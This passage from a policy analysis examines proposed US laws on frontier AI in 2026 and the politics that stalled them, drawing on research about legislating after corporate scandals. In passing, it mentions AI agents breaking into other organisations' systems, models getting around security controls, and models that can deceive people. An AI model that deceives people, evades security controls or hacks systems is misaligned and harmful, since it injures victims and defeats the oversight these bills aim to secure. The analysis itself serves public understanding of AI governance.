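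These characteristics are easier to test for, but existing models already have some of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection, using the sponsors' descriptions of current systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and the new department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a lab might be able to keep a model by changing it. This reply is only partly convincing, because nobody has a reliable method for removing a model's ability to deceive people. The definitions also need to be precise because individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts can strike down a criminal law that does not tell people clearly what it forbids.

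This proposal would burden labs more than any other, because they would have to stop their most advanced work until a department was set up and its rules were written. A company that broke the ban could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Critics, including some in the technology industry, told Casar that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek one, but the pause would begin before any other country had agreed. Casar answers that no other industry gets to set its own level of acceptable risk. That is a good argument for some regulation, but it does not address the concern about foreign competitors.

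Several lab employees nonetheless support the ban, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely well or extremely badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the AI Kill Switch Act, praised the ban's sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the ban, is planning a narrower bill that would target models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

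### The bills compared

The table leaves out Cantwell's and Warner's proposals, which are parts of policy frameworks.

| Bill | Main duty | Trigger | Enforcer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Do not punish staff who report dangers | A report to a manager, the authorities or Congress | Labor Department; the employee in court | Reinstatement and double back pay |
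| FRONTIER Act, regular duties | Publish a framework, report incidents and accept audits | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | Usually up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Suspend or restrict a model | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary; US attorney general | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison |
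| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Submit models for government testing | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Compensate victims of hacking by AI agents | A hacking incident | Victims in court | Damages |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down, and use it if ordered | Cost and revenue thresholds; for an order, an incident | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
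| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Do not build superintelligence; pause advanced development | A system's capabilities | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |

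## Whether to legislate at once, judged by earlier corporate scandals

By December 2026, members of Congress had a bill for almost every remedy under discussion and had to decide how fast to act. If they legislate soon after a failure, while the facts are still coming out, they may write bad rules. But if they wait, the public may lose interest and the companies may regain their influence. Scholars of earlier corporate scandals disagree about which danger is greater.

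### Why attention rises and fades

The political scientist John Kingdon explained the timing of new laws in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The public worries about certain problems, specialists promote certain solutions, and elections and the national mood favour certain kinds of action, but these three usually develop separately. A policy window is a short period when someone can bring them together. Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs", and they have often promoted the same proposal for years.

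A failure can create an opportunity to legislate if it is a "focusing event", which *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines as sudden, rare and harmful. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated the debate. Interest groups often responded by trying to widen or contain the issue.

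Some disasters lead to much less legislation than others. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After fourteen years of deadlock over oil spills, Congress passed a law in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez polluted the Alaskan coast. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less legislation, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to a debate that was already highly polarised. The failures at AI labs are closer to Three Mile Island because they too are hard to see, and television can't show much of a breach recorded in server logs.

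Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close. People may feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done little. Advocates may give up after failing to get a vote, another crisis may take over the news, or the officials who cared may leave office. A window may also close because nobody has a proposal ready.

Drafting a bill beforehand matters because writing it, holding hearings and negotiating with the other party can easily take longer than public attention lasts. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could introduce it so soon after the Hugging Face breach because they already had a draft. But an old draft may not address the new failure, as the AI Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing shows.

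### Romano's case against haste

The best-known argument against legislating in a crisis concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Enron, an energy company, revealed in autumn 2001 that it had misstated its earnings, and went bankrupt in December. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but the full Senate did not debate one until July, after the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed another huge accounting fraud. President Bush signed the act on 30 July.

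Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, objects to four of the act's rules. Congress required every member of a company's audit committee, which oversees its accounts, to be an independent director. It also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, banned company loans to executives, and made chief executives and finance chiefs certify the accounts.

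Romano first asks whether research supported these rules. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found no benefit from making every member independent, and one had inconsistent results. She considers three of the other five unreliable. Most studies of auditors' other services did not support banning them, and the two on certification had conflicting results. Her case against the loan ban is thinner because it rests mainly on one study, which found that executives who borrowed enough to buy 100 shares ended up owning eight more on average.

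She then shows how little Congress discussed this research. Only five of 63 witnesses at 17 hearings mentioned data on auditors' other services, and the only study that any member cited supported the ban. Of the 53 senators who spoke in the main debate, 23 discussed criminal penalties, while eight discussed audit committees and six discussed loans. Both chambers' bills originally required companies only to disclose the loans. The Senate changed this to a ban through a floor amendment, without debate.

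Romano argues that these rules passed because the crisis had weakened their opponents. In 2000, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, had tried to stop auditors from selling other services and had to settle for a partial ban. Enron's collapse then discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the whole accounting profession. The S&P 500 share index lost more than a third of its value in a year, and congressional elections were due in November. Republicans accepted the Democrats' bill because they feared that voters would blame them for blocking reform. Romano recommends making the four rules optional for companies and requiring Congress to review emergency laws periodically.

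Her account of the process is more convincing than her verdict on the rules. She acknowledges that such studies cannot prove causation and that much of the research came out after Congress voted. Four of the 16 audit committee studies measured ordinary business performance, which a rule against fraud might not improve even if it worked. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that Congress did not vet the act in the usual way but thinks the act improved how companies were run. He adds that the evidence could not yet show whether the benefits of some provisions exceeded their costs.

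### Coffee's case for using a crisis

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepts that major investor protection laws tend to follow crashes but doesn't conclude that legislators should wait. Investors are numerous and scattered, and he calls them a "latent group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for people who share an interest but each have too little at stake to organise. Banks and accounting firms are fewer and richer, and each has much more to lose from a new rule, so in normal times they usually prevail.

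After a crisis, angry investors give politicians a reason to take up their cause. Once the anger fades, organised interests regain their influence and work to weaken the law through exemptions, delays and small budgets for regulators. On Coffee's account, reformers are most likely to lose if they wait for calmer times.

Romano's own evidence supports much of this. Levitt spent years on his proposal while he ran the SEC, but both parties backed the accountants against him. Congress passed most of what he wanted within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy. Public confidence in the new law also faded quickly. In the polls she collected, 66% of Americans expected it to have a major effect on corporate wrongdoing when Bush signed it. Five weeks later, only about half expected it to make a real difference, though the pollsters' questions differed slightly. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller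 companies from having an outside auditor check their internal controls.

But a crisis also helps bad proposals pass. After Enron collapsed, Congress revived a stalled campaign finance bill, although Romano points out that Enron's political donations had nothing to do with the collapse. Coffee's account of when reform is possible is persuasive, but legislators can't use it to judge which reforms are worth passing.

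They also disagree about the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Coffee blames organised interests for frustrating it, whereas Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, traces its costly implementation to the politics that produced it. *Dodd-Frank*, a working paper from the University of Sheffield, concludes that financial companies' opposition to a new consumer protection agency was ineffective because they were divided. The AI industry is also divided, as it was over California's SB 53.

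Coffee's reasoning applies at least as well to AI as to finance. Shareholders know which companies they own, whereas people a frontier model might harm usually don't know it in advance. Romano's complaint about ignored research is harder to apply because there are no comparable studies of frontier AI laws. Congress would have to wait years for them, and some of the evidence could come only from laws already in force.

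### Two centuries of scandals and regulation

Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) statistically tested the relationship between scandals and new rules in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*. They searched newspapers, histories and legal records from 26 countries for the years 1800 to 2015, although for most countries the data start later. They found 2,244 corporate scandals, including 888 about accounting, and 1,081 new regulations on financial reporting, company governance and investor protection. At least two members of the team classified each case separately.

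The researchers then asked whether scandals help to predict regulation, using a model that in simplified form looks like this:

chance of new regulation this year = effect of scandals in the past three years + effect of regulation in the past three years + effects of the country and its economy

The first model includes past regulation because countries that have recently regulated may keep regulating whether or not there is a scandal. A second model tests whether regulation predicts later scandals, rather than the reverse.

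Hail and colleagues found that corporate scandals and regulation each predict the other. A country with a scandal in each of the previous three years was 6% more likely to introduce new regulation than one with none. A country with regulation in each of those years was 12% more likely to have a new scandal. Past regulation predicted new regulation better than scandals did, which suggests that much rule-making continues without scandals.

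The link from scandals to regulation appeared in emerging markets but not in developed economies as a group, and it disappeared after 1970. By then scandals were so common that the test had few scandal-free years for comparison. Japan, for example, had only eight between 1970 and 2015. A member of Congress should therefore not treat the overall result as a forecast for the United States today.

The study cannot show that scandals cause regulation. A stock market crash might both expose frauds and make voters demand new rules. The link from regulation to later scandals is even harder to interpret. Companies may move their misconduct to areas the new rules don't cover, or the rules may have unintended effects. New rules may also turn accepted conduct into a scandal. After Congress banned the bribery of foreign officials in 1977, the SEC brought eight cases in the first ten years and more than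 50 in the first twenty. Hail and colleagues admit that they cannot separate these explanations, yet they conclude that regulations "do not curb corporate misconduct". That conclusion is too strong, because nobody knows how many scandals there would have been without the rules.

The study also cannot settle the dispute between Romano and Coffee, because it records whether a country passed a regulation but not how carefully legislators wrote it. Individual cases are more useful for comparing hasty laws with considered ones.

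### Enron, Boeing and Facebook

| | Enron | Boeing 737 MAX | Facebook and Cambridge Analytica | AI labs, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from failure to federal law | About nine months | 26 months from the first crash, 21 from the second | No general privacy law | No law by 4 December 2026 |
| Drafts beforehand | Long-standing proposals | Few, so investigators supplied much of the content | Several privacy bills | Several bills |
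| Visible harm | Lost savings and jobs | 346 deaths | Misuse of up to 87 million people's data | Break-ins at other organisations |
| Technical difficulty | Moderate | High, but public bodies had experts | Moderate | High, with few independent experts |

In both the Enron scandal and OpenAI's 2023 crisis, directors failed to control management, and reformers already had proposals for how companies should be run. But Enron's collapse cost many voters money, and a falling stock market made the problem seem widespread. The AI episodes have had no comparable effect, and the labs have not lost political strength as the accountants did after Enron. Anthropic listed its shares four months after the Hugging Face breach.

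Flight control software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Congress had no suitable draft bill ready. Three weeks before the first crash, it had passed a law encouraging the FAA to leave more safety certification to manufacturers.

Investigators had to supply the ideas instead. A House committee collected about 600,000 pages of records and reported in September 2020. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December as part of a large spending bill. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about critical systems such as the 737 MAX's software, and the FAA has more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. These rules fit the failure much better than some of Sarbanes-Oxley's did,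 but they did not prevent a manufacturing fault from causing a panel to blow off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

The Hugging Face breach resembles the Boeing case because a complex system behaved dangerously and outsiders depended on the company for much of the evidence. But nobody died, and the United States has no AI equivalent of the FAA or the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Congress could safely take 21 months over Boeing partly because regulators had grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. If labs can continue the activity that caused an accident, the public remains at risk during a long investigation.

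The Facebook case most resembles the AI episodes. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Most had never installed the app themselves but had friends who did. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress within a month, and some senators' questions showed that they barely understood the company's business. Members of Congress already had privacy bills to work from and introduced more.

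Lawmakers' limited understanding does not explain why no general privacy law followed. Members had had four years to learn the subject when a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The bill never reached the House floor. The main disputes were over whether federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals could sue.

California moved much faster because it had a draft and a deadline. Campaigners had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure to the voters in November 2018, and the legislature passed its own version in June so that they would withdraw theirs. That law then made a federal one harder to pass, since many Californian members of Congress did not want their state's protections weakened. Congress faces a similar problem over AI now that California, New York and Illinois have their own laws.

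Hugging Face is an identifiable victim with its own records, whereas few Facebook users could show that the misuse of their data had harmed them. This difference should make it easier to agree on a law about AI agents that break into computers than on one about privacy in general.

A second failure also helped in both cases that led to a federal law. The Senate debated its bill after WorldCom followed Enron, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash made the first look less like an isolated accident. Labs have disclosed more incidents since the Hugging Face breach, and these may have the same effect. But Facebook had more data scandals after 2018, and Congress still passed no general privacy law.

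### Which parts of an AI bill can wait

Lawmakers can pass some measures now and leave others for later. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting are good candidates to go first, because legislators have worked on the wording for some time, states have begun to try such measures, and Congress could correct mistakes easily. Incident reports would also provide evidence for later rules.

Lawmakers should be more cautious with provisions that could stop a lab's work or declare a model safe. For example, Congress has never tested the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk, and getting it wrong could be expensive or dangerous. Committees should hold hearings on such provisions even if they are in a hurry, and be wary of last-minute changes like the one that turned a disclosure rule for executive loans into a ban.

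The periodic review that Romano proposes would let Congress correct its mistakes. Coffee's argument suggests a risk, since the review might take place after the public has lost interest but while the labs are still lobbying. The risk is greater if the rules expire by default. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would lapse unless Congress renewed it, so the labs could end it just by blocking a vote. If the rules stayed in force until Congress changed them, opponents would need to win a vote to change them.

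## Getting a bill through Congress in 2026

By September 2026, Congress had most of what Kingdon thought a new law needed: a problem in the news, finished draft bills and an election two months away. By 4 December, it had still passed no legislation on frontier models.

### The warnings of September 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised the labs' priorities. On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), the company wanted common protocols for testing and independent assessment, and clear rules on reporting incidents. Labs would have to give prompt written notice when a model got around security controls, and to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend before releasing it.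 OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard that Congress later adopts. It had also argued for federal rules when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September, calling for slower development of frontier models to leave more time for safety measures and independent evaluations. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, said they supported slowing down.

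The House of Representatives was about to leave Washington until after the elections of 3 November. By 11 September its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, had received a letter urging him to cancel the break, according to Solender's *Scoop* (2026). On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The signatories included Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, who had sponsored the main House bills. MeriTalk reports that they cited the review by METR and Redwood Research and called the incidents "warning shots". They also noted that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

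President Trump had already rejected new rules. On 14 September, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also called the issue a "hoax". Johnson told reporters the next day that the companies could "self-police". On 16 September, he cancelled the following day's votes and sent members home for more than six weeks, according to CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms*.

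The Senate stayed in session longer. Its Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

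Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate but lets a single senator block the bill. His bill would have required a kill switch controlled by AI companies, not the government. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

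### The White House accord and the elections

Trump's alternative to a law was an accord he signed on 29 September with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as a set of mostly voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, that did not rule out later regulation. Outside audits would be an improvement for labs that don't have them, but a company can back out of a voluntary accord, much as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

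On 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, the party would need four Republican senators to end debate. It would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override a veto if every member voted.

Jeffries is set to become speaker in January. House Democrats elected Lieu as chair of their caucus, their fourth most senior post. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was working with the incoming committee heads on "comprehensive legislation" and wanted to start in January, according to WFTV, but he had not published a bill. AP reports that the leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident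 reporting, and that members had not agreed which to include in a final bill.

### What voters think

In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". AP's article doesn't include the full question or the other options. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of job losses, fake videos or rogue agents, and each concern calls for a different law. The poll also took place in a month of unusually alarming news, so the figure might fall once the subject leaves the headlines.

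Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But they don't give the question's exact wording, and the result combines two subjects. Many people object to data centers because of electricity prices or local construction. The same answer could have come from a voter who opposed a new data center, one who feared losing control of AI, or one who wanted less regulation.

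The two polls are reasonable evidence that voters are worried and that AI mattered in the election. They don't show that a majority wants audits, a kill switch or any other particular remedy, so each party can claim that voters asked for its own plan.

### Johnson's claim that Congress lacked information

Johnson explained the wait by saying that if he called an emergency session to regulate AI, "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like". Shutt, in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*, quotes him as saying that Congress did not have "the latest information" because its members were not inside the labs, whose technology had advanced well beyond what the House's AI task force described in December 2024.

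Johnson was right that the labs knew much more than Congress about their newest models, though moments earlier he had cited the task force's 273-page report as proof that Congress would not be "caught flat-footed". The task force's chair, Obernolte, was in the House when Johnson spoke and had already written a bill to deal with that gap. His FRONTIER Act would make labs report incidents and admit auditors, which would give the government some of the information Johnson said it lacked. The government would not get that information if the companies were left to police themselves.

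His claim is a more convincing reason to delay rules on when a model is safe enough to release than to delay whistleblower protection, which requires no inside knowledge of the latest models.

### Preemption of state law

Congress began arguing about preemption before it took up any of the current bills. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill. Supporters then tried to put preemption in the defense bill, but negotiators left it out in December, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. Trump responded with an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group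 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The current dispute is over whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor. If Congress gave labs 72 hours to report an incident, California could no longer allow 15 days under either approach. A state could still require a report within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would turn the FRONTIER Act's near-ceiling into a floor.

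Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Definitions that differ from state to state would cause problems. But the small businesses he mentions do not train models with 10²⁶ operations, and the three state laws on frontier models have much in common.

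CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, it gives little indication of what Congress would gain by overriding the few that deal with catastrophic risk.

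In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but told the panel Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. That would give companies most of the consistency they want, but under stricter rules than many of them would choose.

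Obernolte and Lieu introduced a whistleblower bill together, but they disagree about how much power states should have, and perhaps about how far to trust a future Congress to update its own rules. Lieu would reject a law that treated federal standards as a ceiling on state rules, while Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's floor by the start of December. Better technical understanding would not have settled this dispute, since both men know more about computing than almost anyone else in Congress.

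### Opposition from the White House

Trump can veto any bill, and Republican leaders in the House have mostly followed him. His administration has opposed even modest state laws. Fiefia's bill in Utah, which resembled California's SB 53, would have required published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. A Utah House committee approved it unanimously. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

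Despite the letter, Trump might accept the same duties in a federal law, because the administration also objects to states making the rules. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. But the subjects AP lists from the framework include children's safety, electricity costs and censorship, not the loss of control over a frontier model. Democrats could support Trump's priorities in exchange for safety rules, though Daniels doubts the deal would satisfy their voters.

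This obstacle is hard to blame on ignorance, because Trump has had access to the heads of the leading labs, including two who wanted more regulation. His administration's action against Anthropic in June showed that it was willing to restrict a model when officials saw a danger, but the administration opposed rules that would constrain itself or the companies. More evidence of danger could still change Trump's mind, but a briefing on how models work is less likely to.

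### The argument about China

Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Trump argued similarly that whoever wins in AI "wins".

The strength of this argument depends on the bill. A year-long pause for American labs while Chinese labs carried on could erase much of the American lead, and Sanders and Casar's ban is open to that objection. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours would take a few employees away from other work, and might make American models harder to steal if officials learned of security failures sooner. Johnson did not always distinguish between the two kinds of bill. On 15 September he warned against "a moratorium on the development of AI", which most of the bills before him did not contain.

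Technical understanding would help more here than with preemption or the veto. A member who knew roughly how long an audit takes and how far behind Chinese labs are could tell which proposals would give up a meaningful part of the US lead. But members who agreed on the length of a delay could still disagree about how much added safety would justify it.

### Lobbying and election spending

AI labs don't lobby as a bloc, and Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. In the same week that several chief executives seemed to agree on the need for oversight, their companies disagreed about the only bill the Senate's leaders were negotiating. OpenAI supported the Senate talks between Cruz and Klobuchar, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings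 belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

Companies also spend money on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. After the elections, more than 50 advocacy groups accused it of spending millions to obstruct regulation. They asked Schumer and Jeffries not to give committee chairs to members who take money from groups like Leading the Future, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

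The groups making the accusation give no total, and nobody has shown that the money changed a particular vote on frontier models. Spending can also deter members from proposing a bill, which is hard to detect. The clearest recent example of successful lobbying is Nvidia's 2025 campaign, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers of AI chips priority over foreign ones. Negotiators dropped the act from that year's defense bill. The act's sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

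Lobbying doesn't always work. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and he signed it anyway.

Good technical advisers give members of Congress some defence against lobbyists, but a member who understands a bill perfectly may still decide not to support it for fear of a well-funded election opponent.

### Competition between committees

Several committees handle AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act is before the House commerce and science committees, and the AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who is set to lead the science committee, named AI one of her three legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

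Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed bringing the Senate's work on AI together under a select committee, a panel created for one subject. Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Under his plan, the existing committees would keep working on near-term bills while the joint committee developed proposals that spanned their subjects, as Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

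Members who run existing committees were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, said he wanted to see the details, and Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee "makes no sense", according to WFTV. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Jeffries had not ruled out a panel in October, and Schumer had not taken a position by 1 December.

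The existing committees have fair reasons to oppose a new panel, as well as selfish ones. They already have staff, draft bills and relationships with agencies, while a new panel would need months to hire people. A member who lost a dispute in one committee could also reopen it in the other. But a new panel could employ technical specialists whom no single committee can justify hiring, and Van Hollen's plan would let the existing committees continue their work in the meantime.

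In this unusual case, competition over jurisdiction could keep Congress from getting better technical advice. Members who understood AI better would see how many committees it concerns, but that wouldn't make a chair want to give up power. The dispute also can't be why nothing passed in September, because Hickenlooper's proposal became an issue only after the elections.

The elections may matter more than the outcome of this dispute. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell expects to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, although no chair is official before 3 January. Chairs decide which bills reach a vote, and Cantwell opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is weak.

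### The calendar

The House left in September without acting on AI. It had met on 72 days in 2026, and 20 more voting days were scheduled before the end of the year. Shutt reports that it had spent less than two weeks in session during August and September combined. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had asked for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing AI agents, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

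Some senators doubted that Congress could pass anything difficult. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who asked "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing Congress's failures on election security and the budget.

Yet in the same weeks Congress passed a large and contentious bill that rewrote environmental permitting rules, some of which dated from 1969. The Senate passed it by 63 votes to 32 on 19 November and the House on 1 December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Senior members of both parties had negotiated the bill throughout the two-year Congress and published a compromise text by 30 September, and Trump strongly supported it.

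The comparison suggests that the calendar was a secondary obstacle. Johnson had offered to recall the House at 48 hours' notice if the Senate passed important bills. A short calendar hurts a bill most when its supporters are still arguing over the text, and on 30 September the Senate had no agreed AI text to publish. More technical knowledge earlier in the year might have sped up the drafting, but it would not have given the sponsors the president's support.

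### Nvidia's chief executive and the defense bill

Chip export limits faced the same short legislative calendar and also affected a powerful company, Nvidia. Nvidia is a supplier rather than a lab, and it designs most of the chips that labs use to train frontier models.

On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Five days later, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who had reinstated him by 23 November, according to Lau and colleagues.

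When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws, according to AP. The episode supports a narrow version of her argument. Nvidia's board, like OpenAI's in 2023, parted with its chief executive and took him back within days under outside pressure, though at Nvidia the pressure came from the president. But the episode isn't evidence about how labs test models or report accidents. Export controls on Nvidia's chips were also already law, and members of both parties criticised how the Commerce Department had enforced them. A new statute would not necessarily have improved enforcement.

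The scandal gave new force to bills that had been in Congress for months. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Jeffries called for "ironclad" export controls in the defense bill on the day Huang was reinstated, according to Parks's *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back* (2026). Johnson also supported adding chip limits.

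Including a measure in the defense bill helps it become law because Trump wants the military spending the bill authorises. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that the president would have to sign "almost anything" in it. Lab safety rules could have passed the same way if congressional leaders had agreed to include them.

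| | Chip export limits | Safety rules for labs |
|---|---|---|
| House leaders | Johnson and Jeffries both in favour | Jeffries in favour, Johnson for self-policing |
| Trump | Supports keeping Blackwell chips from China | Opposes new rules |
| Competition with China | The main reason for the limits | The main reason opponents give for waiting |
| State laws | No serious dispute | Floor or ceiling unresolved |
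| Text | Three bills, one approved 42 to 2 by a House committee in January | Competing drafts, with the FRONTIER Act under revision |

Leaders of both parties in Congress wanted the chip bills and went ahead with them despite serious doubts about the technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned that the tracking mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that the software would defeat a determined smuggler.

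That confidence can be a mistake. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting for the 1998 defense bill, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he fears that chip buyers will do the same. His example is a good reason to examine what chip buyers could buy instead, although satellite makers in 1998 may have found substitutes more easily than buyers of the most advanced AI chips could today.

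The executive branch had also acted on chips before Congress. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips going to data centers anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Congress was therefore extending a policy the administration partly shared, whereas on lab safety it would have had to overrule the administration's policy.

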